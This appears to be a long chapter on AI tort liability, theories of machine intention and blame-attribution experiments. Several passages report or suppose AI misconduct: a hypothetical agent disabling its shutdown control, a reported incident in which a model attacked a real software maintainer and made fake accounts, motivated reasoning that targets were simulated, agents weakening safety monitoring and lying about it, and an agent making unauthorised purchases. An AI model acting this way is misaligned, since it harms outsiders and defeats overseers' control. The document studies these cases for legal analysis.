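Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the $8,000 of expected harm that remains after the check. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 why this matters. Suppose the update will earn the developer $14,000 through faster deliveries. Under negligence, the developer spends $9,000 on the check, owes nothing for later injuries and gains $5,000. Pedestrians bear the $8,000, so the release causes an expected net loss of $3,000. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to bear that loss itself and would hold the update back.

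A judge could in principle call the release itself negligent. In practice courts look at how carefully a company did something and seldom at how much of it the company did. They would ask whether anyone checked the routes, but probably not whether the courier company needed forty robots or could have managed with thirty. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company, which knows what the extra ten are worth. (It also gives pedestrians less financial reason to keep out of the robots' way, but few people will risk a broken wrist because somebody else would pay for it.)

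The argument for strict liability is strongest for activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them. American courts already apply it to some of these. Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour keeping a pet tiger and someone blasting dynamite nearby. Weil thinks the law should treat the development of the most advanced AI the same way. AI agents pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is adequate for them if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. According to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (2026), the idea was gaining support by October 2026.

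### Precautions that outsiders cannot see

So far we have assumed that the court knows about the route check and its cost. Suppose the developer could also halve the remaining risk by spending $2,000 to change how it rewards speed in training, but only its own engineers know this. Under negligence, it gains nothing from the change because no claimant will ever accuse it of failing to make it. Under strict liability, it spends $2,000 and saves $4,000. The Institute for Law & AI presumably has this in mind when it says that one advantage of liability is that it can reward the best precautions, not just reasonable ones.

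Courts may often miss a lack of reasonable care when developers build learned systems, since the standard for AI is still unsettled. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) suggests a remedy short of strict liability. If a claimant showed that an injury resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or best practice, the court would presume the developer liable unless the developer proved otherwise. It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, who has the records. But the presumption would not help with the speed reward if nobody outside the company had written about it.

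### The AI agent as an employee

Vicarious liability already solves a version of this problem. If a cycle courier rides carelessly and hits someone, the courier company pays, even if it hired and trained the rider well. The company can then decide whether to train riders more, stop paying them per parcel, or send out fewer of them. It is also more likely than the rider to have the money.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies this part of the law to AI agents built on language models. A principal, the person or company an agent acts for, can be at fault for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. A principal can also be vicariously liable for what the agent does within the job, though generally not if the agent is an independent contractor. Courts decide whether an agent is an independent contractor by reading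 the contract and looking at how much control the principal had.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, lists several parties who shape what an AI agent does: the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds a product around it, and the user. Its example is an imaginary literary agency called LitAI, whose software pitches a new author's book to hundreds of publishers. If the software lied to a publisher, it would be pitching on the author's orders, but LitAI's instructions take priority over the author's, and another company may have trained the model. The paper concludes that LitAI is the only plausible legal agent and should bear full responsibility for its software. It also warns that companies like LitAI often use their terms of service to limit what customers can recover.

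Employees also take care because they want to protect their wages and reputations, and AI agents have neither. *Agents Aren't Agents* emphasizes this difference because it means liability cannot discipline a model. For deterrence, this seems a smaller problem than the paper suggests. Vicarious liability works by putting pressure on the employer, and a developer can retrain its software more directly than an employer can change a worker's habits.

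The lack of a wrongdoer is a harder problem to solve. A robot cannot commit a wrong in English law, so the courier company would be liable for a careless cyclist but not, on the same ground, for a robot that took the same corner in the same way. The company could therefore avoid some liability by replacing cyclists with robots. Under strict liability, it would make no difference whether a machine can do wrong.

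The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* proposes that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. A court could then rule that an agent had acted illegally, so there would at least be a wrong for which some company could be held responsible. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would instead judge the companies by objective standards of behaviour.

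### Harm that nobody can pay for

Every rule so far assumes that the developer can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a start-up with only $100,000 builds the robot. It can't lose more than that, so cutting the risk of injury from 5% to 2% lowers its expected loss from $5,000 to $2,000. The route check that does this costs $9,000, so even under strict liability the start-up has no financial reason to run it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Victims may also not be fully compensated, as may happen to people with claims against the chatbot company Character.AI after its bankruptcy in October 2026.

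Even the largest companies are judgment-proof in a big enough disaster. In a Noema essay, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Insurance can help with smaller losses. An insurer has more money than a start-up, and it can require a route check before selling a policy, or charge more to a developer that skips one. But if it can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium, and insurance weakens their reason to take care.

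In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described American insurers as preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for government measures to build up an AI insurance market.

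In its 26 October 2026 prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

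Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from later investor lawsuits, so this warning is not a forecast. But Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller bill, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

### Charging for the near miss

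Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts collect them beforehand. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been part of something far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard, advertised by the Berkman Klein Center as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he combined this proposal with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

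Here is how it might work, with invented numbers. An AI agent that runs the pumps at a waterworks disables a shutdown control so that it can finish its task, and it floods a street. The damage is $2 million, which the developer can easily pay. Suppose that releasing the agent carried a 1 in 20 chance of such an accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, because an agent that resists shutdown could do so somewhere much more dangerous.

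1. The developer and its insurers could pay at most $100 billion, so $9.9 trillion of the catastrophe is beyond the reach of any court.
2. A 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss has an expected cost of $99 million, which the developer imposed on everyone else by releasing the agent.
3. The accident happens in only one release out of 20, so when it does happen the court charges 20 times $99 million, or $1.98 billion, on top of the $2 million.

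Suppose that $30 million of safety work would halve both risks. Under ordinary strict liability, the work would save the developer only about $550,000 in expected payments, so a company that cared only about money would not do it. The punitive damages add $49.5 million to the saving, which then exceeds the cost of the work.

The developer might find it cheaper to prevent floods and do nothing about the catastrophe. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies could eliminate such "warning shots" without doing much about the larger danger, so he wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated. If a faulty water gauge caused the flood, the developer would owe little or nothing extra. If the agent caused it by disabling its own shutdown control, the developer would owe a great deal more. This is the right distinction,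 but someone would have to estimate the correlation without ever having seen the catastrophe.

The same is true of the 1 in 100,000 chance. The punitive award should be $198 million if the real chance is 1 in a million, and almost $20 billion if it is 1 in 10,000. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability works even when people disagree widely about how large the risks are. This is true of ordinary strict liability, because each company acts on its own estimate and the court waits to see what harm occurs, but not of Weil's punitive damages, because the court has to choose one of the estimates.

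American law is also an obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer could defend itself by saying that nobody meant any harm. A legislature could change that rule but not the Constitution, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ratio in the waterworks case is 990 to one. Weil's best hope is probably that courts would count the harm that might have happened, as some earlier decisions allow.

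### The case against strict liability

The update withheld because of strict liability would have earned the developer $14,000. Suppose it would also have been worth $5,000 to people who got their parcels sooner at no extra charge. Its total benefit would then have exceeded its full cost by $2,000, and strict liability blocked a useful product. This is the strongest version of the worry that liability hampers innovation, and it matters most for products whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, says that liability rules must not hamper innovation or choke off competition. The firm has an obvious interest in low liability, though that doesn't make it wrong. But a government that wants faster deliveries could subsidise them and keep strict liability, so that a pedestrian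 whose wrist was broken would still be compensated.

Compulsory insurance costs small developers more, relative to their size, than it costs large companies. But if the law exempts small developers, a start-up again has no reason to run the route check. Kahn adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' markets. Both effects are plausible. Someone who gives a model away cannot charge users for the risk or stop them from altering it, and a developer that must pay for any harm a courier company causes with its robots may prefer to deliver the parcels itself.

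The developer may also not be the one who could have prevented the harm. The courier company decided that one employee should watch twelve robots. If the developer pays for every collision, the courier company has less reason to hire a second person. Economists would put liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Haykel thinks this is often the developer, because it controls the design and the training data. That is surely right for the shortcut behind the shelter, but not for the number of robots each employee watches.

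Companies can settle some of this by contract, as Gabison and Xian suggest. The developer could promise to cover the courier company's losses from bad updates, and the courier company could promise to keep staff watching its screens. According to Sellers, Anthropic has made promises to cover losses with no upper limit. The pedestrian has no contract with either company, so the pedestrian mostly needs whichever company the law holds liable to be able to pay.

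Users who are partly to blame can lose their claims altogether. Haykel describes how a reporter logged Operator, an OpenAI agent, in to a grocery account, and it spent $31.43 of the reporter's money on eggs without permission. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, someone even 1% at fault recovers nothing in negligence. In most other states the cut-off is around half, and developers can often argue that the user was at least that much to blame.

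### Protection in exchange for disclosure

Some legislators would instead offer developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Under the RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, a developer would not be liable for errors its system made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, was using it. The professional would be responsible for the advice. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and maintain documentation on matters such as training data, known failures and intended uses, and it would lose the protection if it was reckless or fraudulent.

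This makes sense where the professional can check the work. An engineer who can recalculate a beam's load can easily catch a wrong answer. A doctor in a district with no pathologist, using a system like Matthias's cancer detector, can't check its results or retrain it. The bill would also move liability on to professionals as their insurers, Lucas reports, are starting to exclude AI from coverage. It would change nothing for the pedestrian, because monitoring delivery robots on a screen doesn't require a licence.

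The May 2025 version of California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general charter private bodies to certify developers after an audit. Certified developers would get a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Haykel objects that these bodies would need developers as customers and might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. The attorney general could withdraw a charter, but might not have the expertise to know when to do so.

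### What the theory takes for granted

The results for the $9,000 check assume that injured people sue and win. If only one in three does, the check saves the developer $4,000 instead of $12,000, so the developer skips it even under strict liability. Courts could triple the damages to compensate, but they would have to know how many victims never sue.

The theory also assumes that a company makes decisions like one person carefully weighing costs and benefits. A manager who will have changed jobs before the trial may care more about this quarter's customers. Anthropic told investors that holding back a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An article in Lawfare argues that one irresponsible company can also weaken its rivals' reasons to be careful.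 Economists have studied for decades whether liability changes how doctors and drivers behave, with mixed results. AI developers have faced so few judgments that nobody can yet say whether they respond more strongly than doctors and drivers do.

This uncertainty is one reason some scholars give liability a smaller role. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. A regulator can order a route check before anyone gets hurt, whether or not the developer could pay a judgment. But the regulator has to know that the check exists, and it is no more likely than a court to hear about the $2,000 change to the speed reward.

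## What it would mean for a learned system to intend something

Fraud, battery and most serious crimes require somebody to have had a particular intent, while negligence and strict liability do not. Whether a learned system could have such an intent depends on what an intention is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Four accounts of intention

On the most demanding account, an intention is a conscious state. Someone who intends to catch a train is aware of aiming to catch it. The Model Penal Code similarly defines purpose as a person's "conscious object". On this account the delivery robot almost certainly intends nothing. There is no agreed test of consciousness for more sophisticated systems, so the account is of little use to a court.

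*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions, which defines them by their role in planning. A woman who intends to be in Leeds by noon has to work out how to get there. She rules out plans that conflict with it, such as lunch in London, and if her train stops for an hour, she looks for another way. She must think that arriving by noon is possible, but she need not intend every side effect she expects, such as being tired afterwards. Software could in principle do all this without being conscious. The delivery robot does little of it, while an AI agent that works for hours on one task and changes its approach when blocked does a good deal more.

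Daniel Dennett's account requires even less. On his view, a system has beliefs and intentions if treating it as having them is a good way to predict its behaviour. A dispatcher who thinks of the robot as wanting to arrive quickly could predict the shortcut behind the shelter, and perhaps other shortcuts nobody has found yet. By this standard, even a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Dennett accepts that, but a thermostat is simple enough that a mechanical description predicts it just as well, whereas nobody has a usable mechanical description of a large language model.

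The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has proposed that a language model, which is trained to continue text, plays a character in conversation, much as an actor does but without an actor's own aims behind the part. On this view, a chatbot that threatens a user is continuing a familiar kind of story. Shanahan doesn't think this makes the chatbot harmless, because a user who sends money to a swindler the chatbot is playing still loses the money.

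Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, starts from a similar idea but is more open to attributing intention to AI. To predict the next word, a model has to infer what the likely author of the text believed and wanted. These inferences then shape what it writes, much as people's intentions shape what they say. Andreas thinks such models can be building blocks for systems that act intentionally. If a goal represented in the model steers an agent's actions for hours, it is hard to say how playing a character with that goal differs from having the goal.

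### Putting numbers on blame and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer definitions that one can calculate. An agent is to blame for a harm to the degree that a different choice would have made the harm less likely, with a discount if the other choice was costly. (Few people would blame a man for not saving a stranger at the price of his own life.)

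Degree of blame = (p − p′) × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

Here p is the probability of the harm given what the agent did, and p′ is its probability under the alternative. Whoever applies the formula chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any option. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest figure that any of them gives.

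Suppose the robot's developer has to release the update because it also fixes a brake fault, and releases it without running any route checks. As before, the chance of a serious injury is 5% with no check, 2% with one and 1% with two, and each check costs $9,000.

| What it could have done | Drop in the chance of injury | Extra cost | Blame if N = $20,000 | Blame if N = $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
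| One check | 0.03 | $9,000 | 0.0165 | 0.027 |
| Two checks | 0.04 | $18,000 | 0.004 | 0.032 |

The developer's degree of blame is 0.0165 with the smaller N, for skipping the first check, and 0.032 with the larger N, for skipping both checks. With the larger N, even a developer that ran one check has a degree of blame of 0.009, although it would not be negligent under the Hand formula.

The formula ignores how bad the harm is, so a 5% chance of a broken wrist and a 5% chance of a thousand deaths give the same figure. It can also assign hardly any blame to each fisherman in a fleet that empties a fishery, because the fish would have run out whatever he did, while assigning almost all the blame to the fleet as a whole. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the fleet's blame among its members. The same problem arises when a chain of AI companies each contribute a little to a harm.

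Blame in this sense doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm. The test for intention is roughly whether the agent would have acted differently if its action had made no difference to the outcome. Suppose training gives the robot a point for each second it saves and takes away a million points for hitting someone. The shortcut saves 40 seconds and carries a 1 in 500,000 chance of a collision, or about a 5% chance each month over 25,000 trips. The ordinary route saves no time and carries no risk. The robot takes the shortcut because it is worth 38 points on average (40 for the time saved, minus 2 for the risk of a collision), while the ordinary route is worth none.

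- To test whether the robot intended to save time, give it the 40 points whichever way it goes. The ordinary route is now worth 40 and the shortcut still 38. The robot would switch, so it intended to save time.
- To test whether it intended to hit someone, charge it the expected 2 points whichever way it goes. The ordinary route is now worth −2 and the shortcut 38. The robot would not switch, so it did not intend a collision.

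This assumes that the robot maximises its points, which training encourages but does not guarantee. The answer can also depend on how one models the case, and lawyers on opposite sides would choose different models. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it on to a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model treats them as one event, the same person intends the death.

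### Testing a model for intentions

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but correct a flaw. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends only the best result it thinks possible. A video app that gets the most viewing time when users fall asleep with it running would therefore intend them to fall asleep, even though it can't make them do so. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend only what it believes it can bring about.

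An AI system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues add a version of their definition of intention that relies on behaviour alone. An experimenter guarantees some outcome in advance and watches whether the system acts differently. If it does, that outcome was among its reasons for acting as it did before. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice for itself however its circumstances change, and that changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

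They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is usually at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers put the coin in front of a trained player, it ignored the coin and kept heading for the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. Another player, trained on levels with coins in many places, went for the coin. Both had been rewarded for collecting coins. A system evidently does not automatically adopt its developer's purpose, so proving what the system aims at does not prove what its developer wanted.

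Ward and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 by changing its prompts. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user medical help. In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple".

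In a third case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest, however, that the added sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or made GPT-4 favour caution over helpfulness. These cases were single demonstrations, so they illustrate the method but don't measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. Even a thermostat passes the test, since it stops heating when somebody else warms the room. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it fits best where a system behaves like a rational agent, which is close to Dennett's position.

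### Side effects count in law

The robot's collision was a side effect of saving time, but criminal law does not always excuse side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) builds on the law's own categories because Ashton thinks definitions drawn from psychology or ethics would protect programmers less well in court. Direct intent means aiming at a result. It covers the means as well as the end, so an English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt him. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who hits someone with a hopeless shot from a great distance intended to hit them.

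Oblique intent covers side effects. A man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money may not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will. An English jury may infer intent to kill or seriously injure if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. Under their definition, he does not intend to destroy the car, but a criminal court could well decide otherwise. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds oblique intent to the formal accounts, with a definition that can be applied without knowing what the system values.

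Ashton expects algorithms to do harm mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else, which makes oblique intent the more useful category. The robot lacks even oblique intent, because a 1 in 500,000 chance of a collision per trip is far from a virtual certainty. But a company with 4,000 such robots would make 2.5 million trips a month and could expect about five collisions. A manager who keeps the shortcut would know that some robot will soon hit somebody, but not which one. Courts would hesitate to call this intent, since car makers also know that some of their cars will hit people.

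Intent also depends on what the accused actually foresaw. Ashton quotes an English judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and points out that an algorithm can be inspected. Inspection can show what software predicted if it records its predictions, but some reinforcement learning systems learn what to do without predicting results, so an investigator would find no forecast inside them. A developer might then benefit from having built such a system. Ashton notes that courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as knowledge, and thinks a workable definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for an owner to claim ignorance of what its system was doing.

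### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained further on the narrow task of writing insecure code could give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation, which fits the views of Shanahan and Andreas, is that a model trained on examples of sabotage may infer that their author is malicious and then write as that person would on any subject.

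*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) finds that the misconduct is broad but uneven, so that the same model behaves badly on some questions and acceptably on others. Varying the schedule of the narrow training did not help much, and the researchers found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The unevenness is a reason to doubt that the model has acquired a plan to do harm in Bratman's sense, because such plans are supposed to stay fairly constant across situations.

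### Replaying an attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has published more direct evidence of a model pursuing a goal at other people's expense. In July 2026 it tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, the usual cyber safeguards were off, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

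During that run, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. This matters for intent, because someone who shoots at what he takes for a dummy does not intend to shoot a person. Mythos 5 arrived at its mistaken belief on its own. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which the mistaken belief came from testers, who had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access when a misconfiguration had made this false.

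Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the belief explained the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either questioned the model about the maintainer or let it continue with a simulated internet. When questioned, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope once about four pieces had been added. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

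Six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This mismatch between their answers and their behavior depends partly on the question. It was clear in three models when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Across all the models, every clearly invalid reason the researchers counted favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the task continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but their evidence for that cause is indirect.

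They then put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, none of which permitted attacks on outsiders.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
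| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low attack rates do not all mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The newer Claude models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it believed the whole test environment was fake, its 32% attack rate is weaker evidence of what it would do to real people, though the attacks still broke the task's rules.

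By Bratman's criteria, Mythos 5 comes close to having intended the attack. It pursued a goal through many steps, worked around obstacles and gave up mainly when it couldn't get past them. It responded unevenly to reasons. Evidence that the attack would hurt someone changed its answers but not its actions, while a direct prohibition usually stopped it. People can also know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and Fischer and Ravizza's account of control doesn't excuse them. But Shanahan would probably say that the model was playing a careful assistant when the researchers questioned it and a determined hacker during the task, and that neither character represents the model itself.

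Experiments like this can show that a system pursues a goal steadily and which reasons make it stop, but not that it feels anything. Without an account of why moral agency doesn't require feeling, they don't show that the system is a moral agent. Even its written reasoning is uncertain evidence because, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

A developer may be unable to explain such behaviour either. Suppose a company's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, one of them then falsely denied it, and the company could not work out why. Ward and colleagues' test might help. If the agents weakened the monitoring only to get on with their work, they should leave it alone when it is not in the way. If they weaken it even then, escaping oversight would look more like a goal in itself. An outsider would need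 access to the agents to run the test.

### What a developer can foresee after publication

A developer can foresee behaviour that it can't explain, and published experiments add to what it should foresee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly believes a medicine is safe for a heart patient because he was too lazy to read the literature that warns against it. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read it. Suppose the robot's developer believed the chance of injury was 0.1% without a route check and 0.04% with one, but published studies pointed to 5% and 2%. Its degree of blame for skipping the check would be fifty times as high using the published figures as using its own.

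AISI's publications show how quickly a harm can become foreseeable. On 21 July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking skills. It disclosed the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September, and released the replays on 23 October. Early in 2026, a company that gave a capable model a hard hacking challenge and an open internet connection might have argued that nobody could have expected the model to attack outsiders. By November that argument was very weak, because negligence does not require the company to have foreseen the particular victim or method.

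Emergent misalignment has also become more foreseeable. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity on a set of questions, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict how badly it would answer them afterwards. A developer might therefore be able to look for trouble before starting that training. But each of these results covers only some cases. The AISI experiments used hacking challenges, so they would do little to help the pedestrian whose wrist was broken in an accident with a delivery robot.

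A developer's own findings can count against it more heavily than other people's. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which is easier to prove if the company wrote about it. OpenAI has published an account of how it reduced a model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission. After finding that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, it trained them to do better and added a monitor that can pause a session. If a later model caused harm by acting without permission, a claimant could use that account to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, and OpenAI could use it to show that it had tried to prevent it. A company that never investigates its models leaves no such record. To hold it liable for negligence, a court would have to find that it should have investigated, and other developers' published results would be some of the best evidence for that.

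## Experiments on whom people blame

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a company took reasonable care, and jurors bring their own ideas about machines. Psychologists study those ideas mainly with vignettes, short invented stories in which they change one detail and keep the rest the same. Each participant reads a version and rates how much blame the people, companies and machines in it deserve.

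For a developer, the most important question is whether people blame it less when a story describes the machine as having a mind or acting alone. The experiments mostly suggest that people blame the machine as well as the company, rather than shifting blame from the company to the machine. The one exception depends on how the researcher asked the question.

### The robot that knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about a story in which Jarvis, who manages potato fields, uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee in some versions, and a subcontracting company or a robot "who can take his own decisions" in others. The versions also varied in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether local people fell ill or heavy rain prevented this.

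Participants ascribed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the human and the company. They showed no special preference for more cautious phrases, such as saying that the robot "had information", when these were available. But the story had told them that Jarvis knew, so they may have been repeating it. Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the type of agent did. It accounted for about 22% of the variation in blame left over by the other factors, compared with about 4% for the type of agent.

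When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company. More surprisingly, if the robot knew about the pollution, participants blamed it less when people fell ill than when nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suspect that a real injury makes people look for a human who is responsible. Their experiment can't confirm this because they didn't ask participants about the robot's makers.

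People do not always blame machines less than they blame humans. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants blamed robots that gave moral advice more than humans who gave the same advice. One 2025 study found that people blamed humans and AI similarly in healthcare, while another from that year found that they assigned more responsibility to the AI in everyday collaboration.

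### Moving blame or adding to it

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that gave high-status people priority for Covid vaccines, or one that censored important news. Some of them learned that the vaccine AI was called Tay, was tall and thirty years old, and had a dog. Participants found an AI with a personality more at fault than one without. They also found its programmers and the company slightly more at fault, but those differences could be due to chance.

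A further experiment, with 101 people, had a different result. In its scenario, an AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. In some versions, the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar. Compared with the versions where the AI was nameless, participants gave Tony a larger share of the responsibility and the company a smaller one. But this time they had to divide 100% among the AI, its management team, the programmer, the company and the government, so a larger share for the AI meant less for the others. The evidence is also weak. Joo used one-tailed tests, which are designed to detect a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither shift would have passed the usual threshold in a two-tailed test.

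Joo's initial survey of 180 people also asked participants to divide 100% of the responsibility. For each additional point they gave an AI on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had, participants assigned it about four percentage points more responsibility and the company about three fewer. Even so, the AI's average share was under 8%, compared with 40% for the programmer and 35% for the company.

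The most recent test concerns AI agents. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with British and American participants, all about an AI that breaks into bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the break-ins. In another, the user only asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses the method. One study, with 159 participants, added the developer to both versions. People blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the method, but blamed the developer about equally in both versions.

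| Case | Change in the story | Blame for the machine | Blame for the company or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines and censored news (free ratings, 1 to 7) | A plain AI becomes one with a personality | 2.4 → 3.0 | 5.6 → 6.0 |
| Violent videos (shares of 100%) | A plain AI becomes one with a personality | 6% → 10% | 29% → 23% |
| Bank break-ins (free ratings, 0 to 100) | An AI under orders becomes one that chooses the method | 49 → 68 | 78 → 82 |

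The bank comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI's conduct, because the developer's conduct changed too. Where the user ordered the break-ins, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, and released it anyway to beat its competitors. Where the AI chose the method, the developer had skipped the tests. The law would usually treat the first as worse, since it looks like recklessness and the second like negligence, so one might have expected people to blame the developer less in the second. But the first version also had a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame. I would put more weight on this study if it had held the developer's conduct fixed.

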